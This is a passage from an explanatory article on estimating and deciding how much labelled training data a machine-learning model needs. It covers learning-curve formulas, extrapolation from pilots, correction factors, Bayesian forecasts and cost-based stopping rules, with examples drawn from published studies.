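### Thirty tasks and 32 labelled examples

Je and Raffel removed most of these differences by fine-tuning one model, Llama 3.1 8B, in the same way on all 30 of their tasks, at seven training set sizes from 50 to 5,000 examples. They measured improvement on a scale from 0, the accuracy before fine-tuning, to 1, an assumed ceiling equal to the human score on the task or the model's best score, whichever was higher.

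The average height of the learning curve, a measure of how quickly the model learns a task, ranged from 0.165 for yes-or-no questions about a short passage to 0.770 for a puzzle about the order of events. The model matched people after a few dozen examples on some tasks but needed thousands on others. Starting accuracy was of little help in predicting how quickly it would learn. Before fine-tuning, the model got 25% right on the puzzle about events and 20% on tracking objects that people swap, but the curves for these tasks averaged 0.770 and 0.256. Across all 30 tasks, the correlation between starting accuracy and speed of learning was −0.31.

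Je and Raffel then looked for a signal that a team could measure with very few labels. The gradient for a labelled example is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights would alter the loss on that example fastest. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one also helps with the other. If their gradients conflict, the model has to learn more separate things and probably needs more data.

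Their method first runs the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples and finds the 10% on which it is least confident. People label 32 of these. The method computes a gradient for each, compares all 496 pairs, and takes the median similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A straight line fitted to other tasks then predicts the average height of the new task's curve:

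H = 0.310 + 0.545 × similarity.

To get from H to a number of labels, Je and Raffel assume that the whole curve has the shape x^((1−H)/H), where x = log n / log 5,000. The average height of this function is exactly H. To reach a share y of the possible improvement, a team then needs

n = 5,000^(y^(H/(1−H))).

For spotting drug side effects, where the measured H was 0.664, this gives about 67 examples for 70% of the improvement and about 1,000 for 90%. For swapped objects, it gives about 1,900 for 70% and 3,700 for 90%.

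The predictions of H were off by 0.086 on average, compared with 0.13 for estimates based on the size of the gradients or the model's confidence. Simply using the average H of the other 29 tasks for each task does about as well as those estimates, with an error of 0.128, calculated from Je and Raffel's published results. The 32 labels therefore reduce the error by about a third compared with knowing nothing about the task. The remaining error still has a large effect on n. If the true H is 0.664, the estimate for 70% of the improvement should be 67 examples, but it is 186 if the prediction is 0.086 too low and 19 if it is 0.086 too high.

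Je and Raffel compared three ways to reach a target. A team can label all 5,000 examples at once and train one model. It can work upwards through the seven sizes, retraining at each, until it reaches the target. Or it can start at the predicted size and continue upwards only if that size misses the target. The table gives averages over the tasks. Unneeded labels are those beyond the smallest size that would have reached the target.

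| Target | All at once: unneeded labels | In steps: extra training runs | Prediction first: unneeded labels | Prediction first: extra training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3,860 | 3 | 219 | 1 |
| 80% | 3,209 | 4 | 748 | 1 |
| 90% | 2,602 | 5 | 701 | 1 |
| 95% | 1,699 | 5 | 1,115 | 1 |

Working in steps wasted no labels but needed more training runs than labelling everything at once, so the best choice depends on the price of a run, including staff time, relative to the price of a label. At the 70% target, buying all 5,000 labels is cheaper than working in steps only if a run costs more than about 1,290 labels, or $900 at 70 cents a label. At the 95% target, a run must cost more than 340 labels, or about $240. Starting from the prediction is the cheapest of the three methods only if a run costs between about 280 and 580 labels at the 95% target, or between 110 and about 3,600 at the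 70% target.

These figures depend on the assumption that the model can reach the ceiling within 5,000 examples. This was reasonable for most of the tasks, as average accuracy rose by only 0.3 points when Je and Raffel went from 5,000 to 10,000 examples. But on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and on questions from medical entrance exams, the model was still below about 75% of human performance after 10,000 examples. The predicted sizes were less accurate for tasks like these. A team aiming for 95% of human performance on such a task might use its whole budget without getting close, and it could not know beforehand that its task was of this kind.

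The method also assumes that the score never drops as n grows. When a larger training set gave a worse model, Je and Raffel kept the earlier, better score. On ten further tasks, some of which required the model to write answers instead of choosing them, gradient similarity still correlated with speed of learning, but the average error in H rose to 0.109.

The constants 0.310 and 0.545 apply only to Llama 3.1 8B. For Mistral 7B, another open model, they are 0.357 and 0.797, and the predictions were less reliable. Using the method with a new model requires first fine-tuning that model on a collection of fully labelled tasks, which takes 210 training runs in Je and Raffel's design.

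## Estimating the required size from a pilot

The prediction from 32 labels uses constants from other tasks. With a pilot, a small labelled set bought before the main order, a team can instead measure part of the project's own learning curve. The team trains models on subsets of the pilot, fits a formula to their scores and calculates the training-set size at which the fitted curve reaches the target.

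### From pilot scores to a required size

Suppose a team wants 87% accuracy and has labelled 1,000 randomly chosen training examples, plus a separate test set. It shuffles the 1,000 examples and makes nested subsets from the first 100, the first 316 and all 1,000. (A real pilot would use more sizes, also spaced by a constant factor.) The team trains a new model on each subset and scores each model on the test set. It then reshuffles, repeats the runs and averages the scores, so that the results depend less on which examples ended up in each subset.

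Next, the team looks for the values of a, b and g that minimise

Σ w_i·(V_i − a + b·n_i^(−g))²,

where V_i is the score of run i, n_i is its training-set size and w_i is its weight. This is weighted least squares. Large runs get more weight because their scores vary less and because they lie closer to the sizes the team wants to predict. A common choice is w = n / (e·(1 − e)), where e is the run's error rate. On the example curve V(n) = 0.90 − 0.8·n^(−0.4), a run on 1,000 examples then counts about 14 times as much as a run on 100. A numerical routine finds the minimum, usually within limits such as a ≤ 1.

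The last step is the inversion described earlier,

n* = (b / (a − V*))^(1/g).

If the fit recovers the example curve exactly, a target of 0.87 gives n* = (0.8/0.03)^2.5, or about 3,700, so the team needs about 2,700 more labels.

Johnson, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting accuracy on large datasets from smaller pilot data*, tested this method on document classification. They trained fastText, a quick text classifier, at 13 subset sizes with 1,079 combinations of settings and eight shuffles, for a total of about 112,000 training runs per collection of documents. That many runs would be infeasible for a large neural network. They then used only 10% or 50% of each collection to predict the error rate after training on all of it.

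From a 10% pilot, the predictions typically missed the true error rate by 9.9% of its value, and from a 50% pilot by 2.0%. These figures depend on tuning the settings separately for every subset. When Johnson and colleagues tuned once on the whole pilot, the misses grew to 15.1% and 3.2%. Settings that suit half the data can do very badly on 1% of it, which makes the curve too steep at small sizes, and a simple power law then predicts too low an error at full size. Fits that weighted all runs equally were also generally worse. Even the 10% pilots in the final evaluation held 45,000 to 360,000 documents, far more than the annotation projects described so far.

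### Why inversion magnifies error

Suppose the fit gets b and g right but misses the asymptote by Δ. The estimated size is then the true n* multiplied by

((a − V*) / (a + Δ − V*))^(1/g).

On the example curve with a target of 0.87, the gap a − V* is three points. If the fitted asymptote is 0.89 instead of 0.90, the gap shrinks to two points and n* rises from 3,700 to about 10,100. If it is 0.91, n* falls to about 1,800. If the fitted exponent is off by 0.02 while a and b are correct, n* is about 5,700 or 2,500, depending on the direction of the error.

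The exponent 1/g makes this worse on slow curves. With g = 0.2, an asymptote one point too low would multiply n* by 7.6 instead of 2.8. Near 3,700 labels, the example curve rises by only a third of a point per 1,000 labels, so an error of a third of a point in its height shifts the estimate by about 1,000 labels.

The errors in a, b and g partly cancel because the fitted curve has to pass near the pilot scores. The table shows five power laws that all pass through 77.3% at 100 labels and 85.0% at 1,000.

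| Asymptote a | Exponent g | Score with 316 labels | n* for 87% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 0.60 | 82.4% | 15,000 |
| 88% | 0.54 | 82.3% | 7,700 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 82.0% | 3,700 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 81.7% | 2,500 |
| 100% | 0.18 | 81.5% | 2,300 |

At 316 labels, all five scores lie within a point of one another. The standard error there on a 1,000-item test set is 1.2 points, so a pilot with one run per size could not tell the curves apart, even though the largest n* is more than six times the smallest. The uncertainty in n* is also asymmetric. Overestimating the asymptote by ten points cuts n* by about 40%, while underestimating it by 2.5 points quadruples it. A symmetric interval such as "3,700 plus or minus something" therefore describes the uncertainty badly, because the upper bound can be infinite.

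### Power, exponential, logarithmic or arctan

All of this assumed that the team had picked the right formula. Three alternatives to the power law are common. The exponential, a − b·e^(−cn), halves the remaining gap to its ceiling each time n grows by a fixed amount. The logarithmic curve, c·ln(n) + d, gains the same number of points with each tenfold increase in n and has no ceiling. The arctan curve shifts and stretches the S-shaped arctangent function so that its upper part fits the scores. It has a ceiling, and for large n the remaining gap shrinks roughly as 1/n, like a power law with g = 1.

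The table shows each formula fitted to the same three scores from the example curve, which are 77.3% at 100 labels, 82.0% at 316 and 85.0% at 1,000.

| Formula | Predicted score with 10,000 labels | Ceiling | n* for 87% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 88.0% | 90% | 3,700 |
| Exponential | 85.1% | 85.1% | never |
| Logarithmic | 92.9% | none | 1,700 |
| Arctan | 86.6% | 86.8% | never |

The power law is the right formula here because the scores came from one. The exponential and arctan curves also pass through all three pilot scores, and the logarithmic curve, which has only two constants, misses none by more than 0.6 points. A good fit to the pilot is therefore little help in choosing a formula. The arctan and exponential curves flatten too early, so they can give enormous estimates of the data required, while the logarithmic curve flattens too late and gives estimates that are too small.

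Brumen, Černezel and Bošnjak (2021), in *Overview of Machine Learning Process Modelling*, compared power, exponential and logarithmic formulas for learning curves on up to 130 tabular data sets, using decision trees, neural networks, naive Bayes and support vector machines. They fitted each formula to the first quarter, half or three quarters of each curve and measured the error over the whole curve. The power law did best overall, followed by the exponential and then the logarithmic formula. But when they used only the first quarter, which is comparable to what a team has from a small pilot, the squared errors of the power law and the exponential did not differ significantly.

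Other studies found different formulas to be best. On photographs, Mahmood's group at the chipmaker Nvidia found that arctan predicted accuracy best, but a later comparison on 16 image collections found no advantage for it over the power law. A 2026 study of motion sensors found the logarithmic curve best. The formulas' names are also unreliable. *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding* (Chang, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) uses the label "exponential" for a·n^b, which is a power law without an asymptote.

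Chang and colleagues combined three formulas from the power-law family instead of choosing one. They trained a language network on 1% to 10% of the data for four text-classification tasks, fitted the curves, and predicted accuracy at 55% to 100% of the data. The combined predictions were off by about 0.9 points on average. For one of the tasks, film reviews, they also tested weights that favour the larger subsets. The weights reduced the average error from 0.78 to 0.44 points for a power law with an asymptote, and from 4.2 to 2.4 points for one without. Both results concern the predicted score at a given size. They do not show the error in n*, which can be large on a flat curve even when the error in the score is small.

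Another problem with the logarithmic curve is that it eventually exceeds the maximum possible score. In *Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar*, Huang, Prabhakara and colleagues (2025) estimated where such a trend would stop. They had recorded a million radar frames, and the loss of their models fell by about 20% for each tenfold increase in data. To estimate a floor for the loss, they trained a small model on the test set itself. The trend reached that floor at about 100 times their current data. A second estimate, based on the amount of data at which image models stop improving, gave 10 to 1,000 times. Huang and colleagues settled on 100 million frames, or 3,000 hours of recording, which they call a rough estimate.

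### Nvidia's simulated data orders

Until 2022, most work on learning curves judged a formula by how well it predicted the score. Mahmood and colleagues asked how much data a team would buy if it trusted the formula. For each of seven image tasks, including classification, finding objects in photographs and mapping the road around a car, they measured the learning curve up to the full data set and treated it as the true curve. They then simulated a team that had only a pilot, usually 10% of the data, and a target score.

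The simulated team fits a formula to the pilot, calculates n*, and buys that many examples. If the score is still below the target, it adds the new measurement to the fit, recalculates n* and buys again, up to a maximum number of rounds. The simulation estimated each score by linear interpolation between the measured sizes instead of retraining a model after every purchase. This reduced the computation but also removed much of the noise that a real team would face. Mahmood and colleagues tried the power law, the logarithmic curve, arctan and the algebraic root, which also rises and flattens.

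Inverting the fitted curves magnified their errors on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs. The networks needed about 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. The four formulas, fitted to 600,000 images, missed the accuracy at 900,000 by one to six percentage points. Their estimates of the required size were off by 120,000 to 310,000 images, or up to about a third of the true requirement, even though the fits already used two thirds of the data that the target needed.

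From a 10% pilot of about 125,000 images, the formulas did much worse. The typical error in predicted accuracy was 3.2 points for arctan, 17.2 for the logarithmic curve, 23.9 for the power law and 60.1 for the algebraic root. Although arctan had the smallest error, using it with the 67% target would have led the team to collect about 4.5 million images in the first round, five times as many as it needed. As the arctan curve in the table above shows, this can happen when the curve's ceiling lies close to the target, because gaining the last fraction of a point then takes a huge number of examples.

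The other three formulas usually erred in the opposite direction. They predicted that accuracy would rise faster than it did, so the team collected too little data. Mahmood and colleagues measured this with the ratio of data collected to data needed, and reported the lowest ratio across all targets for each task and formula. On ImageNet, the power law's lowest ratio was 0.43 with a single round of collection, so for at least one target the team ended up with less than half the data it needed. The lowest ratio rose to 0.77 with three rounds and 0.85 with five.

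Buying data in more rounds helps because each purchase moves the largest measured size closer to n*, which shortens the next extrapolation. But if the formula is always slightly optimistic, the final training set will still be slightly too small. When to stop buying depends on what a round costs.

### A correction factor, and how it overshoots

The remedy that Mahmood and colleagues proposed is to aim above the target. The team chooses a correction factor c and calculates the size for V* + c instead of V*:

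n = (b / (a − V* − c))^(1/g).

They set c using CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small photographs, as a practice task. They simulated the purchases with c = 0, then raised c until the simulated team met every target. They repeated this for each combination of formula and number of rounds, and applied the resulting values of c to all the other tasks. The table shows the lowest ratios for the power law on ImageNet and on nuScenes, a collection of driving data, where the task was to map a car's surroundings from above.

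| Rounds | ImageNet, no correction | ImageNet, corrected | Road maps, no correction | Road maps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 24.58 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 1.07 |

With five rounds and the correction, the power law collected at least 7% more data than necessary on both tasks, which is a good result for a team that would otherwise miss its target. With one round, the same method collected about 25 times too much data for the road maps, and the algebraic root collected 51 times too much. The table gives the lowest ratio over all targets, so the excess was at least this large for every target.

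On the example curve, with a target of 0.87, a correction of one point raises the order from 3,700 labels to 10,100. Two points raise it to 57,000, and with three points the corrected target equals the asymptote, so no order is large enough. The same c can therefore have little effect on the order when the curve is still climbing steeply and make it far too large when the curve is nearly flat. There is no reason to expect a value of c learned from small photographs of animals and vehicles to suit road maps.

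The correction also does harm where the uncorrected power law already collects enough data. On PASCAL VOC, a standard object-detection dataset, the uncorrected version collected at least 1.08 times the required data in one round. The corrected version collected at least 6.42 times the required data in one round, and twice the required data even with five rounds, because the first round had already collected too much and later rounds can only add data.

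For a team with only one round left, Mahmood and colleagues suggested fitting eight formulas and using the smallest and largest n* as bounds. For image classification, the true requirement fell between the bounds more than 80% of the time. However, the bounds can be too wide to plan with. For locating objects around a car in three dimensions, they contained the true requirement in 83% to 91% of cases, but the average upper bound was 27 to 41 times that requirement.

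They advised planning for up to five rounds and using the correction with one of the three optimistic formulas. The advice to use several rounds has held up better than the fixed correction c, because each round updates the estimate with new measurements. Neither helps much with ill-behaved curves, because the simulation assumed that scores always rise with more data, and by less each time.

### Starting from five examples per class

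The power law can also overestimate how much data is needed. In *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues started from much smaller pilots, usually five images per category, and fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet. In their lead example, the power law estimate was 12 times the amount of data needed to reach the target.

A power law without an asymptote is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but the measured error falls slowly at small n and bends downwards before it becomes straight. A line through the first few points is therefore too shallow and greatly overestimates the data needed to reach the target. Nvidia's pilots contained thousands of images and lay further along the curve, where estimates were usually too low. Whether the estimate is too high or too low thus depends on where the pilot ends, which is one more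 reason to distrust a correction that always adjusts it in the same direction.

Jain and colleagues replaced the straight line with a function in two parts, curved at small sizes and straight beyond a switching point. Five points from one pilot are too few to locate the switching point reliably, so they trained a separate model to predict it from the learning curves of other data sets. On 16 image collections, the average error in predicted accuracy was 5.8 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for the power law and 9.3 for arctan. It would have been 3.8 with the best possible switching point. The power law did better on four of the 16 collections.

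They also limited how much data a team may order in a single round. The fit gives a standard deviation for the predicted score at every size, and the team may order only up to the size where three standard deviations equal a fixed threshold. If the target lies beyond that size, the team orders up to the limit, retrains and fits again. In the lead example, the two-piece curve alone cut the excess from 12 times to 1.9 times the required data, and the limit cut it to 1.2 times but required a second round. This is more sensible than a fixed correction, because the size of the order depends on how uncertain the pilot's predictions are.

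### Fifty X-rays per disease

With a pretrained model, a very small pilot might be enough. Nechaev and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays with 21 kinds of finding, from rib fractures to fluid around the heart. They took four pretrained image networks and trained only a final layer for each finding. Three of the networks had been pretrained on medical images and the fourth, ResNet-50, on ordinary photographs. Training sets contained 5 to 1,000 positive cases, with five normal images for every positive one, and they repeated each run ten times.

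They fitted the power law to the scores from 50 or fewer positive cases and calculated how many cases each network would need for an AUC of 0.90. For XraySigLIP, the strongest network on most findings, the estimate was often small, such as 8 cases for scarring of the lungs, 18 for a tear in the aorta and 53 for a mass in the lung. For ResNet-50, the estimate was more than a million cases, or infinite, for 16 of the 21 findings.

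The study also measured the AUC with all the available training data, which allows a rough check of these estimates. For 16 findings, the fits predicted that XraySigLIP would need fewer than 300 cases to reach an AUC of 0.90, but with all the data it reached 0.90 on only 12 of them. The clearest failure is atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The fit predicted that XraySigLIP would need 67 cases, but its AUC with all the data was 0.81. The estimate for XrayCLIP, another of the medical networks, was 7,071 cases, yet its AUC was 0.89, so a hospital that chose the network with the smaller estimate would have picked the worse one.

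The limits on the fit may have contributed to this. Nechaev and colleagues required every asymptote to lie between 0.80 and 1.00. ResNet-50 ended below 0.80 on 17 findings, so for those the lower limit influenced the asymptote more than the data did. An estimate above a million cases is then useful only as a sign that the network will not realistically reach 0.90.

The paper concludes that the early slope of the curve forecasts the final performance, and the average error in predicted AUC did fall quickly until the fits included about 50 to 100 cases. This supports using a small pilot to separate promising networks from hopeless ones. It gives much weaker support for requesting a specific number of cases, such as 67 or 120, because an error of a few hundredths in AUC is the difference between a successful estimate and a failed one. The case counts also leave out the normal images, which raise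 the total sixfold.

### Motion sensors and the logarithmic curve

Kruzel and Klein (2026), in *Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, trained networks on accelerometer and gyroscope recordings from phones and wearable devices to recognise what a person was doing or where on the body the phone was. They used six data sets with about 103 hours of recordings and trained one network design at ten training-set sizes, from 35,000 to 350,000 samples for tasks with many classes and from 10,000 to 100,000 for tasks with two. They report that a logarithmic curve fitted better than a power law, an exponential or a polynomial.

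To find out how small a pilot could be, they fitted the logarithmic curve to the first two sizes, then the first three, and so on, and compared each fit with the fit to all ten. For tasks with many classes, four of the six data sets came within 5% of the full fit after about four sizes. Getting all six within 2% took nine of the ten sizes, which is too many for a pilot.

This comparison checks one logarithmic curve against another, so it can miss that the true curve isn't logarithmic. On PAMAP2, a data set with 18 activities, the fit to the first two sizes is 31.6·ln(n) − 276.5, which gives an accuracy of 127% at 350,000 samples. The fit to all ten sizes gives 87%. As Kruzel and Klein added sizes, the slope fell at every step, from 31.6 to 10.2. If the true curve were logarithmic, the slope would settle around one value. Its continued fall means that accuracy is levelling off faster than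 any logarithmic curve can.

The sample counts are also doubtful. The network takes one-second windows as input, overlapping by half. One of the data sets contains 1.8 hours of recordings, or about 13,000 windows, yet its learning curve extends to 350,000 samples. The counts must therefore include repeats or refer to something other than distinct windows. A team planning its own recordings should not copy these numbers, but it could copy the procedure and use a formula with a ceiling.

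### A range of curves instead of one

Least squares returns a single curve, while a Bayesian method also keeps the others that fit almost as well. It starts with a prior, a description of which curves are plausible before any measurement, and raises or lowers the probability of each curve according to how well it matches the pilot scores. The forecast at any size is then a range. To decide how many labels to order, a team can calculate n* for each plausible curve and look at the spread. In the table of five power laws above, n* runs from 2,300 to 15,000 labels, and a team can choose a number in that range by comparing the cost of another round with the cost of spare labels.

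Lee and colleagues trained a transformer on 1.6 million of the artificial curves described earlier, which serve as its prior. Given the measured part of a real curve, the network predicts the score at any larger training-set size by assigning a probability to each of 1,000 score intervals. It does this in a single pass, whereas older Bayesian methods have to sample many sets of constants for each new curve.

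They tested the network on several collections of real curves and compared it with formulas fitted to each curve separately. On 72 curves from image classification, its forecasts were typically off by about 3% of the true value, against 8% for a power law with an asymptote and 4% for a more flexible formula that joins several power laws. On 16 curves where the error temporarily rises, the network's forecasts were off by 3%, against 11% for the power law and 5% for the flexible formula. Simpler formulas were more accurate on some smooth curves, such as those from machine translation, probably because the network also has to allow for complications that those curves don't have.

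The width of a forecast's range matters as much as its centre. Lee and colleagues compared how often the truth fell inside each method's stated ranges with how often it should have. The two rates were closer for their network than for a Bayesian power law on every group of curves, but on the image curves a Bayesian version of another simple formula did slightly better than the network. They also let the methods choose which size to measure next, starting from four measurements, and the network's forecasts improved fastest overall. An annotation project can use only part of this advantage, because it can choose freely among sizes within its pilot but cannot measure the curve at 50,000 labels without buying them.

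A Bayesian range is only as reliable as its prior. This prior leaves out breaks after a curve has begun to fall, so the range will be too narrow for a curve that is about to drop suddenly. The range is still better than a single n* for deciding how much data to order, because it shows the uncertainty that comes from having few points.

### When the last score is as good a forecast

A simple baseline for all of these methods is to predict that performance will stay at its last measured value. Its error equals the gain from the extra data, so it is more accurate than a fitted curve whenever that gain is smaller than the curve's error.

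If a learning curve follows a power law with an exponent between 0.07 and 1, each doubling of the training set adds 50% to 95% as much to the score as the doubling before it. A team whose score rose by 1.6 points between 500 and 1,000 labels can therefore expect another 0.8 to 1.5 points at 2,000, whatever the asymptote is. On a 1,000-item test at about 85% accuracy, the standard error of a single score is 1.1 points. The last score is therefore about as good a forecast as any formula over one doubling, and over longer distances once the curve is nearly flat.

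In the motion-sensor study, for example, accuracy on a two-class version of REALDISP, one of the six data sets, rose by about one point between 10,000 and 100,000 samples. Anyone who had measured accuracy at 10,000 samples and assumed it would not improve would have been off by about one point at 100,000.

Even on a steep curve, the last pilot score can be a better forecast than an extrapolation from a poor formula. The two-point fit for PAMAP2 implies an accuracy of about 76% at 70,000 samples. As a forecast for 350,000 samples, that would have been about 11 points too low, judging by the ten-size fit. The logarithmic extrapolation was 40 points too high. In the comparison of four formulas above, the last pilot score of 85.0% was three points below the true 88.0% at 10,000 labels. The exponential curve's error was about the same, and the logarithmic curve's was larger, at 4.9 points. Fitting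 a curve is worthwhile when accuracy is still clearly rising, the pilot has enough repeated runs to show how the curve bends, and the target size is at most a few doublings away.

A team can use the last score to spot a fit that is too optimistic. The score cannot replace n* for choosing a size, though, because it implies that no number of labels would reach a higher target.

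## Deciding when to stop labelling

The required size n* depends on a target score, and there is often no good reason to pick one target over another. Instead of setting a target, a support desk that routes messages can estimate how many more messages the next batch of labels would help it route correctly, and stop buying labels when they would cost more than that improvement is worth.

### Where gains equal costs

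Let v be the value of raising the score from 0 to 1, and c the price of one label. Buying n labels is then worth v·V(n) − c·n. On a power law, one more label adds about b·g·n^(−g−1) to the score. The value of that gain equals the price of the label at

n = (v·b·g / c)^(1/(1+g)).

*Hitting the Target* (Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues, 2021) estimates v by multiplying the number of predictions the model will make in its lifetime by the cost of one mistake. If a support desk expects to route 100,000 messages and loses $5 on each mistake, v is $500,000 and one percentage point of accuracy is worth $5,000. On the example curve, V(n) = 0.90 − 0.8·n^(−0.4), the best size is then about 5,200 labels at $1 each and about 1,000 at $10 each. The price c should cover more than the annotator's pay, and *Reverse Supervision at Scale* (2025) also counts curation, computing, delay and risk.

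The asymptote a does not appear in the formula, but it still affects the result because b and g come from the same fit. Its effect on n* is much larger. The table uses the same five power laws as before, which pass through 77.3% at 100 labels and 85.0% at 1,000.

| Asymptote a | Labels needed for 87% | Best size at $1 a label |
|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 15,000 | 3,600 |
| 88% | 7,700 | 3,900 |
| 90% | 3,700 | 5,200 |
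| 95% | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| 100% | 2,300 | 9,100 |

Missing the best size also adds fairly little to the total cost. If the 90% curve is the true one, labels and avoidable mistakes together cost about $18,300 at 5,200 labels. Buying half as many labels raises the total by about $1,600, and buying twice as many raises it by about $2,100. So a pilot that is too small to estimate n* precisely can still be good enough for this decision.

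Weiss and Tian (2007), in *Maximizing classifier utility when there are data acquisition and modeling costs*, measured such optima by training decision trees on samples of many sizes from 12 data sets. One task was to predict the type of forest on a plot of land, with more than 400,000 training examples available. When one point of accuracy was worth 50,000 examples, total cost was lowest at 185,000 examples. A simple formula they fitted to the learning curve gives about 243,000 at the same prices, 30% too many. They advise teams unsure of v to try several values, and to worry about which is right only if the values lead to different decisions.

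Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn (2007) point out in *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* that money already spent on labels should not affect the decision. Only the price of the next label matters, and it can fall during a project. In *Correction as Annotation*, Pizzorno (2026) describes building a parser, a program that marks the grammatical links between words, for medieval Latin inventories from Marseille. In each of nine rounds, the current model annotated about 200 new sentences and Pizzorno corrected its mistakes. Corrections took 2.6 minutes per sentence in the first round and about half a minute in the last. On the example curve, a fivefold fall in c roughly triples the best training set size.

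### The cost of a round

Each round also has a fixed cost F for retraining, testing and waiting, which raises the cost per label from c to c + F/m in a batch of m labels. If c is $1 and F is $500, a label costs $3.50 in batches of 200 and $1.25 in batches of 2,000. The best training set size on the example curve falls to about 2,100 labels with the small batches and 4,400 with the large ones.

Suppose the support desk has 1,000 labels and wants 5,200. The extra labels are worth about $8,000 more than they cost. Buying them 200 at a time takes 21 rounds, which add $10,500 in costs, more than the gain. A single order takes one round, but the desk would have to know the right size in advance.

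Progressive sampling is a compromise in which the team multiplies the training set by a constant factor, usually two, in each round. Going from 1,000 labels to a million takes ten doublings, and the earlier training runs together take less time than the last one. But in the last doubling, the team can end up buying far more labels than the project needs.

Weiss and Tian compared doubling the training set with growing it in small equal steps, stopping in both cases the first time total cost rose. Small steps usually came within 10% of the lowest possible cost. On protein data, when one point of accuracy was worth 5,000 examples, the total cost was almost three times the optimum with doubling and 11% above it with small steps. But each small step adds little accuracy, so noise more often makes the curve seem to turn down. On the forest data, when one point was worth 200,000 examples, small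 steps stopped too early and cost 16% more than the optimum, compared with 1% for doubling.

Other methods adapt the schedule to the curve. *Adaptive Scheduling for Adaptive Sampling in pos Taggers Construction* (2024) widens or narrows the steps according to the curve's shape and takes extra care where performance is temporarily inflated. *Improving Progressive Sampling via Meta-Learning on Learning Curves* skips some of the rounds. After four sample sizes, it predicts the stopping point from the most similar complete curves from other data sets.

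### Rules that use test scores

The simplest rule is to stop labelling when the model's score on a test set reaches a target. The rule also needs a cap on the number of labels, because the model cannot reach a target above the asymptote of its learning curve.

A slope rule ends labelling when the last batch added less than some threshold, so the stopping point depends on the batch size. On the example curve, a threshold of 0.2 points ends labelling at about 1,000 labels with batches of 100, and at about 3,000 with batches of 500. Dividing c by v gives a threshold in points per label, which doesn't depend on the batch size. For the support desk at $1 a label, it is 0.2 points per 1,000 labels.

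Chang and colleagues applied a slope threshold to their four text-classification tasks. On one set of film reviews, the threshold put saturation at about 9,000 of 47,000 examples, where the estimated accuracy differed by 5.6 points from the accuracy with all the data. On the other three tasks the difference was 2.4 to 2.6 points. Whether stopping there would be a mistake depends on the price of a label. At the support desk's $5,000 a point, 5.6 points are worth $28,000, so the remaining 38,000 film reviews would be worth labelling at 50 cents each but not at $1.

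People also judge the slope by eye. In *How much training data for multiclass/multilabel text classification?*, a thread on the support forum of the annotation tool Prodigy, joebuckle asked how many more labels a classifier with 1,000 examples and a score of 0.41 would need. The reply advised plotting the learning curve and checking whether it still rises over the last quarter. It also recommended a fixed test set, because the tool otherwise draws a new random 20% for every run, which can change the curve even when the labels stay the same.

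Slope rules fail on curves that climb in steps. Pizzorno's parser found the right link and link type for 81.3% of words after round six, 81.7% after round seven and 92.4% after round eight. A team that stopped after the 0.4-point gain in round seven would have missed the 10.7-point gain in round eight. Pizzorno had also rebuilt the model's word vectors (its numerical representations of words) just before round eight, so the new labels may not explain the whole jump.

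A more careful rule uses a confidence interval for the gain. Each doubling on a power-law curve adds less than the one before, so a team can stop once the upper end of the interval for the last gain is too small to justify the cost of the next doubling. Suppose the support desk gained 0.64 points by going from 5,000 to 10,000 labels. Another 10,000 labels cost $10,000, which is worth spending only if they add at least two points. If exactly one of the two models, trained on 5,000 and 10,000 labels, is right on 8% of the test items, a 1,000-item test gives an interval of 1.75 points either way, with an upper end of 2.4 points. The desk would therefore buy the labels, but gain only half a point. With 1,700 test items, the upper end would fall just below two points and the desk would stop.

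The opposite rule, stopping unless the last gain is statistically significant, ends labelling too early. With 1,000 test items, the gain of 1.2 points between 1,000 and 2,000 labels is not significant, so the desk would stop at 2,000, although the next 2,000 labels are worth about $4,600.

Both versions of the rule depend on testing the models on the same items and analysing the difference. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives an example in which this method settled a choice between models after 73 evaluation labels, whereas using separate intervals took 106.

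### Rules that need no test labels

Test labels cost money too, so researchers have looked for signs in the unlabelled data that it is time to stop. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues compared 13 stopping criteria on nine data sets with three kinds of model, and concluded that none is best for every application. The right choice depends on the cost of labels relative to the cost of mistakes.

One of the 13, called stabilizing predictions, compares the last few models on a fixed set of unlabelled items. Labelling stops when their average kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, reaches 0.99. With two equally common classes, a kappa of 0.99 means that two models give the same answer on 99.5% of items. Their accuracies on those items can differ by at most half a percentage point, so their agreement limits how large the latest gain in accuracy could be, without any test labels.

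Half a point of accuracy is still worth $2,500 to the support desk, far more than the batch cost if it was 100 labels at $1 each. Small batches also change a model's predictions only slightly, so agreement can be high while accuracy is still climbing steadily. Models can also agree because they share the same mistakes, or because they haven't started to learn and all put every message in the most common category, in which case they agree perfectly.

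Tomanek and Hahn (2008), in *Approximating Learning Curves for Active-Learning-Driven Annotation*, used disagreement within a committee of models to estimate the shape of the whole learning curve. They trained the committee to find names in text and tracked how often its members disagreed on a separate unlabelled corpus. The disagreement followed the learning curve in simulations and in real annotation work.

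When people correct a model's output instead of labelling from scratch, the share of items they change is another signal that takes no extra work to collect. Pizzorno recommends it for projects without a test set. For one parser, the share fell from 54% of words and punctuation marks to between 14% and 18%, and levelled off after round four. The parser's score on the fixed test set rose from 70.4% after round four to 91.7% after round nine, so stopping when the corrections levelled off would have left the team with a much worse parser.

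### A rule based on the geometry of features

Gupta (2026), in *The Geometry of Saturation*, proposed a stopping rule for simple linear classifiers that take their inputs from a fixed feature extractor. An extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, so that each image becomes a point in space. The rule measures in how many directions the points within a class spread out. This number, the effective rank, is 10 if the spread is equal in ten directions, and lower if a few directions dominate. The saturation index is

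S(K) = effective rank / K,

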